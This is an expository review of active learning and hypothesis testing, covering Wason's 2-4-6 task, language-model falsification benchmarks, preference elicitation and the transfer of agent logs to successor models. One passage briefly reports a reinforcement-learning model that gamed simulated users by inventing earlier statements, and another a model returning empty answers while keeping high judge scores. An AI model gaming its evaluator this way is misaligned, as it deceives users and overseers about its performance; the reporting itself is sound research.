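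Someone who relies on fitting tests asks about cases well inside the guess, while uncertainty sampling selects cases at its edge. We can compare the two on Wason's task by describing each set of three numbers by its two steps, from the first number to the second and from the second to the third. The set 2, 4, 6 has steps of 2 and 2, and the true rule covers every set in which both steps are positive.

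The test 8, 10, 12 fits the guess "increasing by 2", so it cannot show that other steps are allowed. A test at the edge of the guess changes one step slightly. For example, 2, 4, 7 has steps of 2 and 3, and it gets a yes, which refutes the guess. The learner can then widen the guess and test its new edge. The set 2, 4, 5 gets a yes, while 2, 4, 4 and 2, 4, 3 get a no, so the second step has to be positive. A few more tests show the same for the first step, and the learner arrives at "increasing numbers".

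Now suppose the rule accepts increasing numbers and also numbers that fall by more than 100 at each step, such as 500, 300, 100. A learner that tests inside its guess tries only sets that increase. A learner that tests at the edge tries sets with steps close to zero, and it gets a no for every set that falls slightly. These answers make "increasing numbers" look well tested, and a set with steps of −200 looks like an obvious no. Neither learner tries such a set, just as the threshold learner never queried group B. Random testing would turn one up fairly soon, because about 8.5% of sets of numbers from 1 to 1,000 fall by more than 100 at each step, which gives 34 random tests a 95% chance of including one.

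Fitting tests have an advantage over edge tests when the guess leaves out something that matters. If the true rule is "consecutive even numbers", then 1, 3, 5 refutes the guess "increasing by 2". But a learner that looks only at steps has no reason to try 1, 3, 5, because its steps are the same as those of 2, 4, 6. One of Wason's students tried 99, 101, 103 to see whether the guess also held for odd numbers. Tests like this, which vary a feature the guess leaves out, can show that the guess is too broad, and small changes to the features it includes can show that it is too narrow.

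Markant, Settles and Gureckis (2015) describe a continuum based on how many hypotheses influence a person's choice of question. At one end, a person looks for cases that confirm a single guess. At the other, the person weighs all the possible rules and asks the question that would best tell them apart. CAL, which queries wherever the rules that still fit the labels disagree, is close to the second approach. Even a questioner using that approach would miss the falling sets if no rule under consideration included them.

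### Language models on Wason's task

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a harder version of the task. Each starting set of three whole numbers fits four different rules. For example, the numbers in −1, −81, −91 all end in 1, are all negative, get smaller from left to right, and have the smallest number last. The study ran 80 episodes, using each of 20 starting sets once with each of its four rules as the hidden rule. In each episode, the model alternated between stating a guess and testing a set, up to 45 times. It learned whether each test set fit the hidden rule but got no feedback on its guesses. An episode counted as a success if any guess was right, even if the model later abandoned it.

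One language model judged whether each guess matched the hidden rule. Another turned the guess into a short program, which was used to check whether the next test fit the guess or contradicted it. Each model's results agreed with a person's judgment in at least 98.5% of 200 checked cases.

The study counts eleven language models, but three of these are the same Qwen3 models with thinking mode turned on. In thinking mode, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The "ratio" column gives the number of contradicting tests per fitting test when the models had no special prompt:

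| Model | Ratio | Success, no prompt | Success, Think-in-Opposites | Success, Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without thinking mode** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.72 | 23% | 29% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 33% | 36% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.37 | 21% | 38% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 11% | 16% | 14% |
| **With thinking mode** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 21% | 36% | 40% |
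| Qwen3-14B | 0.19 | 34% | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.14 | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.32 | 35% | 46% | 50% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.36 | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 73% | 78% | 78% |

Without special prompts, the models' success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and every model ran more tests that fit its guess than tests that contradicted it. Testing barely helped some models. GPT-4o found the rule in nine of the 80 episodes, each time with its first guess, before it had tested anything.

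The two prompts come from studies of people. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick a feature of the example and test a set with the opposite feature. Dual-Goal uses the labels DAX and MED and asks the model for a rule for each.

According to the abstract, such prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Those figures cover only the six models in thinking mode, whose average rose to 55% with Think-in-Opposites and 57% with Dual-Goal. The same calculation for all eleven rows gives a rise from 32% to 39%. Without thinking mode, the average rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites but fell from 19% to 13% with Dual-Goal.

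Dual-Goal hurt Qwen3-32B without thinking mode the most, lowering its success rate from 33% to 10%. Worse tests cannot explain all of this drop, because the share of episodes in which the opening guess was right, before any test, also fell from 23% to 10%. Stating two rules at once may have been too much for a model that wrote only about 15 tokens (words or parts of words) per turn. In thinking mode, the same model wrote about 1,500 tokens per turn with this prompt, and its success rate rose.

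### More success without more contradicting tests

Across models and prompts, success rates were higher when the ratio of contradicting to fitting tests was higher. Thinking mode was an exception. When Jhaveri and colleagues turned it on for the three Qwen3 models, success rose by 8 to 15 percentage points, but contradicting tests fell from 26–42% of all tests to 12–16%.

The two larger models improved in thinking mode because they found the rule more often after testing, although their opening guesses were right less often. Qwen3-14B found the rule after at least one test in 21% of episodes with thinking mode and 5% without it. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 26% and 10%. Both models apparently learned more from their tests in thinking mode, even though fewer of the tests contradicted their guesses.

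Klayman and Ha argue that a test that fits a guess can still refute it. Suppose a model is told that −1, −81, −91 fits a hidden rule. The rule is "all end in 1", but the model guesses "all odd". If it then tests 3, 5, 7, which fits its guess, the answer is no and the guess is refuted. Jhaveri and colleagues would still count this test as merely seeking confirmation, because they use Wason's ratio. They chose that ratio because their hidden rules are generally broad, but this rule covers only one set in 1,000.

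Jhaveri and colleagues also ran a version in which three Qwen3 models in thinking mode received a list of equally likely candidate rules and had only four tests. The models found the hidden rule in 69% to 79% of episodes. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio of contradicting to fitting tests for the two larger models, but it raised their success rates by at most 2 percentage points. The smallest model's success rate rose from 69% to 78%. Much of the difficulty in the main task may therefore lie in thinking of the right rule, although a short list also leaves less room for better tests to help.

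Training can replace the prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate tests that Qwen3-32B had chosen under the Think-in-Opposites prompt. Qwen3-8B's success rate on new rules then rose from 21% to 59% without that prompt. Training Qwen3-32B on its own prompted tests raised its success rate from 41% to 64%. It also improved from 57% to 77% on a different task, finding out which objects switch on a machine. Qwen3-8B's gains on that task were too small to distinguish from chance.

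### Newer models and rules about words

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tested 12 models, including some from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, on rules about the meaning of words. The hidden rule was a broad category, such as animals, and the three starting words came from a narrower one, such as vertebrates. Each game lasted up to 20 turns. On each turn, the model could test three new words or guess the rule, and it learned whether each guess was right.

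GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding the rule in 75% of 100 games, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. The best model that did not reason before answering reached 41%. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning. GPT-5-Nano, for example, found the rule in only 12% of games. These results are more recent than those for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o, but neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026.

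The models that found the rule most often tended to make fewer tests that fit their own guess (rank correlation −0.78). Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests fit its guess, compared with 66% to 82% for the models that did not reason first. The same relation held across the 1,200 individual games after allowing for differences between models. This agrees with Klayman and Ha, because the starting words suggest guesses that are too narrow, and only tests that contradict such guesses can refute them.

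Bertolazzi and colleagues checked whether models' guesses were narrower than the hidden rule by having a language model compare every guess with the rule. The guess was too narrow in more than half of the turns for all models except GPT-5.2-Chat. They could then count the tests that refuted a guess, which Jhaveri and colleagues' ratio does not do. These made up 59% of tests for GPT-OSS-20B and 18% for Llama-4-Maverick. Models with a larger share of tests that fit their guesses refuted those guesses less often (rank correlation −0.94).

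Each model also gave the answers in its own games, and some were wrong. A person checked a sample of these answers and found that most models were right 85% to 95% of the time. Wrong answers had no clear effect on success after controlling for the share of fitting tests.

A shortage of contradicting tests seems a less likely explanation for the strongest models' failures. In GPT-5.2-Chat's failed games, the share of turns with a guess that only partly overlapped the rule was 27 percentage points higher than in its successful ones. Either kind of test can refute such a guess. In 92% of its failed games, the model at some point guessed a rule about spelling, such as that all the words start with the same letter. Once a model is considering spelling instead of meaning, refuting one guess may only lead it to another spelling rule.

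Both studies show only a correlation between contradicting tests and success, and more capable models may be better at both choosing tests and thinking of rules. The prompts give better evidence of causation because they change the instructions but not the model. They support Wason's advice for models that reason before answering, at least when the hidden rule is usually broader than the guess, but give much weaker support for other models.

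### Learning from questions that somebody else chose

A classifier trained on labels chosen by another classifier may lack examples it needs. In a close equivalent with people, one person chooses the examples and another learns from the same ones. *Self-Directed Learning* (Gureckis and Markant, 2012) reviews what active learning in machines can explain about people who choose what to learn from.

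Markant and Gureckis (2010), in *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*, had 180 students learn to sort circles that differed in size and in the angle of a line across the middle. The students were told that the circles were television antennas that each received one of two channels. The channel depended on one feature for half of the students and on a combination of both features for the rest.

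Within each half, the students learned in one of three ways:

- Choosers adjusted the size and angle of each circle, then saw its channel.
- Partners saw the circles that one particular chooser had made, in the same order and with the same labels.
- Receivers saw circles that the experimenters had drawn at random from two overlapping groups, one for each channel.

Each student saw 128 labelled circles, in eight blocks of 16. After each block, they classified 32 new circles without feedback. Some labels were deliberately wrong, and the students knew that an antenna could occasionally pick up the wrong channel.

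Choosers classified the new circles more accurately than partners or receivers with both kinds of boundary. Partners did not differ reliably from receivers. When both features mattered, even the choosers averaged 75% accuracy. Markant and Gureckis attribute this to people's strong tendency to look for rules about a single feature, which led them to gather evidence for the wrong kind of rule.

The choosers' questions came to resemble uncertainty sampling. They started with circles of all kinds, then chose ones closer to the true boundary. Their circles were closer to the boundary than random ones by the second block when one feature mattered, but only by about the sixth block when both did. Choosers whose circles were closer to the boundary also classified more accurately. The correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.42 with one relevant feature and −0.80 with two.

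Their partners saw the same circles but did not benefit as they did. The correlation for partners was −0.05 with two relevant features and 0.36 with one. In the one-feature case, partners who saw circles close to the boundary may have done slightly worse, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) attribute this kind of difference to a "hypothesis-dependent sampling bias". People choose examples to test their own current idea, and those examples may not test anybody else's. Suppose a chooser believes that only size matters and tries circles of many sizes, all with the line at 30 degrees. The answers show where the channel changes at that angle. A partner who sees the same examples but suspects that the boundary depends on both size and angle learns one point on the boundary but not whether it slopes, and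 cannot request examples at other angles.

The 2014 work uses models of how people test hypotheses to show that this bias can make choosing examples better than receiving them or watching another person choose. A new experiment with partners again found differences that depended on the learner's role and the structure of the problem. In *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, MacDonald and Frank replicated the advantage of choosing.

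Another possible explanation is that choosing makes people pay more attention. In the 2010 experiment, choosers could adjust each circle for as long as they liked, whereas the others saw it for a quarter of a second before its label appeared. The correlations do not show that asking near the boundary helped choosers learn, because a chooser has to know roughly where the boundary is to ask near it. Close questions could therefore be a result of learning well, which would also explain why they did not help the partners. Partners did do better, however, when the circles were close to the boundary implied by their own answers. On average, the circles were closer to the boundary implied by the chooser's answers than to the partner's.

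In this experiment, the chooser's advantage did not pass to a partner along with the examples, even though both were people who could, in principle, have considered the same rules. Partners and receivers had similar results, but this does not show that chosen examples are as good as random ones. The receivers' circles came from two groups, while the test circles were spread evenly over all sizes and angles, so the receivers did not learn from a random sample of the test population. For this reason, the experiment is not quite a test of reusability as defined for classifiers.

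## What follows for an agent that learns a user's rule by asking

An agent that sorts a user's messages has to learn the user's rule from a few answers, and it picks most of the questions itself. Suppose a user wants to see every invoice above 500 euros and anything from the legal department. The agent is a language model that reads 1,000 messages a month and shows the user only those that fit its current guess at the rule. It first guesses that only the invoice amount matters.

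### Thirty hidden errors a month

The agent asks about invoices of 480, 520 and 505 euros, and the user answers no, yes and yes. The threshold must lie between 480 and 505 euros, so the agent puts it halfway, at 492.50, which fits every answer so far.

Suppose 70 of the 1,000 messages are invoices above 500 euros, and another 30 (3%) are from the legal department and contain a small invoice or none at all. Suppose also that invoices near the threshold arrive at a rate of one a month for every four-euro range. The agent then shows about two unwanted invoices a month, those between 492.50 and 500 euros, and one more question at 492 euros would bring this below one. It also hides all 30 of those legal department messages, and more questions about ordinary invoices won't change that.

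The user can see the two unwanted invoices and object to them, but gets no sign that the agent hid 30 of the 100 messages they wanted. Of the 72 messages the agent showed, 70 (97%) were wanted. Its decisions on all 1,000 messages are also about 97% correct, because the user doesn't want most of them. Velipasaoglu and colleagues' news classifiers had the same mix of high precision and low recall.

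### What a random audit would find

The user could check 100 messages drawn at random, including ones the agent hid. The chance that none is a cheap legal message is $0.97^{100}$, or just under 5%. At five messages per working day, the check would take about a month. If the user checked only hidden messages, about 90 would still be necessary, since the agent hides 93% of all messages.

The estimate is rough, as with other small random tests. If three cheap legal messages turn up, the 95% confidence interval for their share is 0.6% to 8.5%, or 6 to 85 messages a month. If none turns up, the share could still be close to 3%.

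This agent can learn more from a single discovery than the threshold classifier could from one label, because it can ask for the user's reason. The classifier needed several labels from group B before its threshold moved. If the agent asks why the user wanted a message about a 40-euro invoice, the answer "because it's from legal" corrects all 30 errors. Without the reason, the agent might conclude that the user wants everything from that sender, or everything that mentions a contract.

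### Language models that write their own questions

A classifier has to pick its questions from a pool, while a language model can write new ones. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4 and 388 participants. The tasks were to predict which articles a participant would read, when they thought it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses they thought a form should accept. GPT-4 questioned participants for five minutes in one of three ways:

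- It invented borderline examples for them to label. For the invoice user, this might be an invoice for 499 euros.
- It asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user wants everything from the legal department.
- It asked open questions, such as which messages the user would hate to miss.

Only the borderline examples resemble uncertainty sampling. In the email task, where the rules consist of many small technical details, they were the only kind of question that clearly improved on asking nothing. Open questions did especially well in the article task, where they beat labels on articles picked at random or for variety. In all three tasks, yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than a paragraph written by the participant, although the study was too small to confirm this for the moral task.

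GPT-4 and the participants then judged separate test cases, which the researchers had collected or written. They did not choose these cases to be close to the questions, so a missed exception could lower the score, but only if the researchers had included a case that involved it. The score is also an average, so a rare exception has little effect on it. This makes the score a poor measure of how many of a user's own messages the agent would get wrong.

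### Questions that promise the most information

More recent methods calculate which question should teach the agent most. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, have a language model list possible answers to the problem, drop those that contradict earlier replies, and propose several new questions. The method then asks the question with the highest expected information gain,

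$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[p(y)] - E_\theta\big[H[p(y \mid \theta)]\big],$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the reply, $\theta$ the thing to discover and $H$ the entropy. The term on the left measures how uncertain the reply is. The term on the right measures how uncertain it would still be if the agent already knew $\theta$. If an agent wants to learn about someone's taste in films, their favourite ice cream is hard to predict but would remain so even if the agent knew all about their film tastes. The two terms cancel, and the question is worth nothing.

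In the invoice example the rule determines every reply, so the term on the right is zero. A price question that splits the remaining thresholds in half yields 1 bit of information. A question about a 40-euro legal invoice yields none if every rule under consideration ignores departments, because those rules all predict a no.

An agent that chooses questions by how much information it expects from them may put off asking about an exception it suspects. If it gives a legal exception a 10% chance, the legal question yields 0.47 bits on average, less than half as much as the price question. There are 2,500 possible thresholds between 480 and 505 euros, counted in cents, so the agent would ask about 11 price questions first. If it ranked questions by how many errors they would prevent, it would ask the legal question first. A 10% chance of 30 errors a month amounts to three expected errors, while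 the next price question removes less than one on average.

Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on 20 Questions, where it found the answer far more often than prompting the model to ask good questions did. With GPT-4o, success at guessing celebrities rose from 45% to 86%. The models were typically overconfident in a few possibilities, so the method also prompts them for varied ones and treats all that remain after filtering as equally likely. When GPT-4o used its unfiltered beliefs instead, its success at guessing animals fell from 93% to 25%.

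A second test was closer to learning a user's rule. A language model played 200 users with different tastes in film and answered five questions as each one. The questioner then recommended ten films, and the simulated user rated them. Choosing questions by information gain raised the ratings somewhat, but choosing them by the uncertainty of the reply alone was no better than prompting. The ratings cover only the films the questioner chose to recommend. If a user loves both westerns and musicals, the questioner can get full marks for ten good westerns without learning about the musicals. By the same measure, the invoice agent would score very well by picking ten invoices above 600 euros.

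### Guessing preferences nobody asked about

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring coverage. Its method, CAPE, learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. For instance, somebody who rejects a conversational tone probably wants formal definitions. CAPE then asks a new user about five of 15 possible preferences and predicts all 15. A response based on these predictions is scored against everything the user cares about, including preferences the agent never asked about.

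CAPE averaged 80.8 on a scale where 0 is a generic response and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user. Assuming the average person's preferences and asking nothing scored 75.5. The choice of questions also made little difference. After five questions, adaptive ones had closed 24% of the performance gap and random ones 21%, so adaptive selection saves the user about one question. Most of the benefit came from the learned links between preferences.

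Such links could help the invoice agent if many similar users also want to see legal messages. They can't help with an exception that only one user has, and the test contains few of those because Bose and colleagues removed preferences held by fewer than three users. The 15 possibilities were also fixed in advance, so the method never had to generate a new one. The test is therefore a good measure of coverage within a known list, but it doesn't measure what the list leaves out.

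### Random comparisons do as well for preference tuning

Developers can train a model on many judgments about which of two answers is better, instead of asking one user questions. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether selecting these pairs carefully helps. They used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The model being trained wrote several answers to each prompt, and an automatic judge compared some of them. The researchers picked the pairs either at random or by keeping the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, and then the pairs whose answers it rated most differently.

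These are some of the results for training models to be harmless. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the tuned model's answer to the original model's. Ability is the change in average accuracy on general tests, in percentage points.

| Model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, chosen | Ability, random | Ability, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
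| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |

The chosen pairs gave no consistent advantage across models, judges and tasks. They also took 180.93 seconds per cycle of selection and training, about 20 times as long as the 8.95 seconds for random pairs. The extra time matters most when the judge is a program. If a person has to read and compare the answers, three minutes of computing may be small next to the time that person spends.

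Selection did avoid some collapses. In the two Gemma-2B rows, average general ability fell sharply with random pairs but stayed almost level with chosen ones. Each average covers only three runs, and the random runs varied so much that one or two bad ones could explain the drop. In one collapse, Gemma-2B ended up returning only empty answers while its win rate stayed above 70%. Because a useless model can still get high scores from its judge, Oh and colleagues recommend checking general ability as well.

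The study covers models with up to 7 billion parameters and one selection strategy, which is only partly uncertainty sampling. Its last step picks pairs that the model rates far apart, while margin sampling picks pairs with close ratings. The tests also measure average quality, not whether the model has learned one person's exceptions. They support random questions as a default that needs little computation, but they don't show that choosing questions by uncertainty would miss the legal department.

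### Users can volunteer exceptions, and models can guess them

The invoice user can answer the question about 505 euros with "yes, and always show me anything from legal". That remark would prevent all 30 errors, but no classifier trained on labels could use it. Participants in Li and colleagues' study could add such detail to any answer. Any agent that talks to its user has this advantage, which is the best reason to doubt that results about classifiers apply unchanged to such agents.

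But it depends on the user thinking of the exception, and questions about prices give them little reason to. People also describe their rules inaccurately. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. In the email task, participants' written descriptions led to slightly worse predictions than no information, although this may have been noise.

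The tests give little evidence of how much real users would volunteer, because Bose and colleagues simulated passive users who answer briefly and add nothing. When they tried talkative simulated users, a comparison model trained by reinforcement learning exploited the set-up by inventing earlier statements, which the simulated user accepted.

A pretrained model might also guess the exception without any hint, since its training data includes a great deal about offices and legal departments. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet requirements that their instructions leave out. The study used 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. In 41.1% of cases, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. For conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations, the figure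 was 22.9%. "Show legal messages whatever the price" is a conditional requirement.

These were GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, and current models probably guess more. The stronger models in the study did better than the weakest. But a model also has to act on what it knows, and the models in Jhaveri and colleagues' study mostly tested cases that fit their current guess. An agent could make better use of its knowledge by listing likely exceptions before it asks about prices and asking the user directly about the most common ones.

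### What a new model can recover from the log

Now suppose the company replaces the language model and keeps the log of questions and answers. If the log contains the three invoices in full, the new model can recover some parts of the rule:

| Part of the rule | Evidence in the log | Can the new model recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants expensive invoices | No at 480, yes at 505 and 520 | Yes |
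| The threshold is 500 euros | No at 480, yes at 505 | To within 25 euros, and 500 is a natural guess |
| The threshold is the same for every department | Three invoices, perhaps all from one department | Only for departments in the log |
| The user wants legal messages at any price | None | No |
| Why the user wants these messages | None, unless the user gave a reason | No |

The new model may well infer that legal messages might matter, but it would have to ask the user to find out. If the log contains only prices and answers, the new model can't even determine which departments the questions covered.

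More questions of the same kind would not help. If the old agent had asked 100 questions, all about ordinary invoices near the threshold, the new model would place the threshold almost exactly but still hide 30 messages a month. If the agent had instead asked about 100 random messages, the new model would misplace the threshold by about 20 euros on average, causing five errors a month. The random sample would also have a 95% chance of including a cheap legal message. If one such message is enough to reveal the exception, the expected total is about six errors a month.

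The old agent's log is therefore worse than a random log of the same length for training a new model that uses departments, but better for training one that uses only the price. A mixture works best here. Eight questions about prices and 92 about random messages would leave about two expected errors a month.

### Notes lose evidence that the raw log keeps

Many agents replace their raw logs with short notes to save space. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) tested what happens when one model uses notes written by another. They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each and had two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, store and read the histories in several formats.

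With free-form notes, the result depended on which model wrote them. Qwen's accuracy was 13.3 percentage points lower with Llama's notes than with its own. Llama's was 9.9 points higher with Qwen's notes, probably because they kept more of the evidence. When both models filled in the same fixed set of fields, changing the writer altered accuracy by about 0.1 points or less. But fixed fields hold only what their designer planned for. A form with a single field for the minimum price would give the new model the price in the invoice rule but leave out the part about the legal department.

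About 80% of the accuracy lost when using notes was due to information the writer had left out or damaged. Rewriting the notes never brought accuracy back to 90% of what the new model achieved with its own notes. Going back to the raw history did so in 34 of 48 cases when Qwen made the repair, but in none when Llama did, because Llama ran out of output space before finishing. A raw log is therefore worth keeping, subject to the user's privacy, though it can only restore facts it recorded.

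Notes about preferences can also turn narrow evidence into a general claim. After three questions about prices, an agent might write "the user wants invoices above 500 euros", and the note would not show its successor that the rule rests on only three answers. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that the summaries models wrote without guidance were often too generic or focused too much on one aspect of a user's taste. They trained a model to write summaries that predict later choices, and its summaries also worked better than those of similar-sized models when two other models used them.

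Summaries of people's conversational preferences predicted their choice of news with 74.9% accuracy, but summaries of their news choices predicted their conversational preferences with only 51.1% accuracy, barely better than guessing. The news clicks apparently contained too little information about what people wanted in a conversation for even a good summary to predict it.

### A new model can inherit the old one's habits

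A raw log preserves evidence, but it also shows the new model how the old one worked. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had agents shop, plan trips and search the web over several sessions, then swapped the model partway through. The new model tended to copy its predecessor's ways of reasoning and searching. This helped when the predecessor was stronger and hurt when it was weaker, even when the stronger and weaker models' histories had the same successes and failures.

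Choi and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B completed 23.7% of its remaining tasks when given the raw history of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, and 29.9% when given a summary. The small model completed 28.6% with the large model's raw history but only 14.7% with a summary. A log full of price questions might similarly lead a new model to keep asking about prices, although the study did not cover questions to users. An agent could keep the raw log for repairs and give a stronger successor a summary listing the kinds of message nobody has asked about.

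Other agents' records can still be useful. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Mistral Large solved 28.9% of tasks with rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had collected from feedback, compared with 6.4% without them. Sonnet also improved with Mistral's rules, from 24.8% to 31.4%, because the two models had solved different tasks. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents benefited from other models' memories, though less than from their own. In *MemCollab* (2026), however, notes taken only from a larger model's work lowered a smaller model's score in mathematics. These memories are mostly about how to do a task, and models can share that knowledge more easily than they can share one user's exceptions.

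### When the old model labels data for the new one

Some systems store what they have learned about a user in the model's weights rather than in text. *Don't Start Over* (2026) points out that these settings become invalid when the model changes. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied this on phones, using 19 people's tags for films. In two upgrades, going back to a model without personal training lowered accuracy by 12 to 15 percentage points.

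Their solution needs no stored labels. The old personal model predicts tags for films the user has already tagged, and the new model learns from those predictions. Across three upgrades, the new model came within 1.7 points of one retrained on the user's real tags.

This works well for films because the old model had learned from the user's own tags and mostly reproduced them. The invoice agent has no user answers to reproduce for the cheap legal messages, so it would label them all "hide", and the new model would learn this as if it were the user's wish. A log that marks whether each label came from the user or a model would at least show that the user had not given an answer for these messages.

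Changing the model can also remove good behaviour that nobody recorded. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. If the old model showed legal messages only because they seemed important, the new one might stop, and the log would contain no reason for it to continue.

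### What experiments show and what is inferred

None of these studies covers the whole invoice case, in which an agent chooses its own questions, misses an exception and then hands its log to another model. The example's error counts come from its assumptions, not from measurements of an agent.

Experiments on language models support several steps of the argument. Models tend to test cases that fit their guess, consider too few possibilities, and meet conditional requirements less often when these are unstated. Notes written by one model can lack information another needs. In the preference-tuning settings Oh and colleagues tested, training on uncertain comparisons worked no better overall than training on random ones.

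The claim that an exception can stay hidden no matter how many questions the agent asks is inferred from classifiers. It is plausible if the agent is confident about the exceptional case and never asks an open question, but less plausible if it invites the user to add things. How often real agents do either is unknown.

The claim that a log of examples chosen by one model can be less useful to a new model than a random log also comes from work on classifiers. The memory studies compare inherited records with the new model's own records or with no records. They don't compare them with a log of randomly chosen questions, which would show whether an agent's log is reusable.
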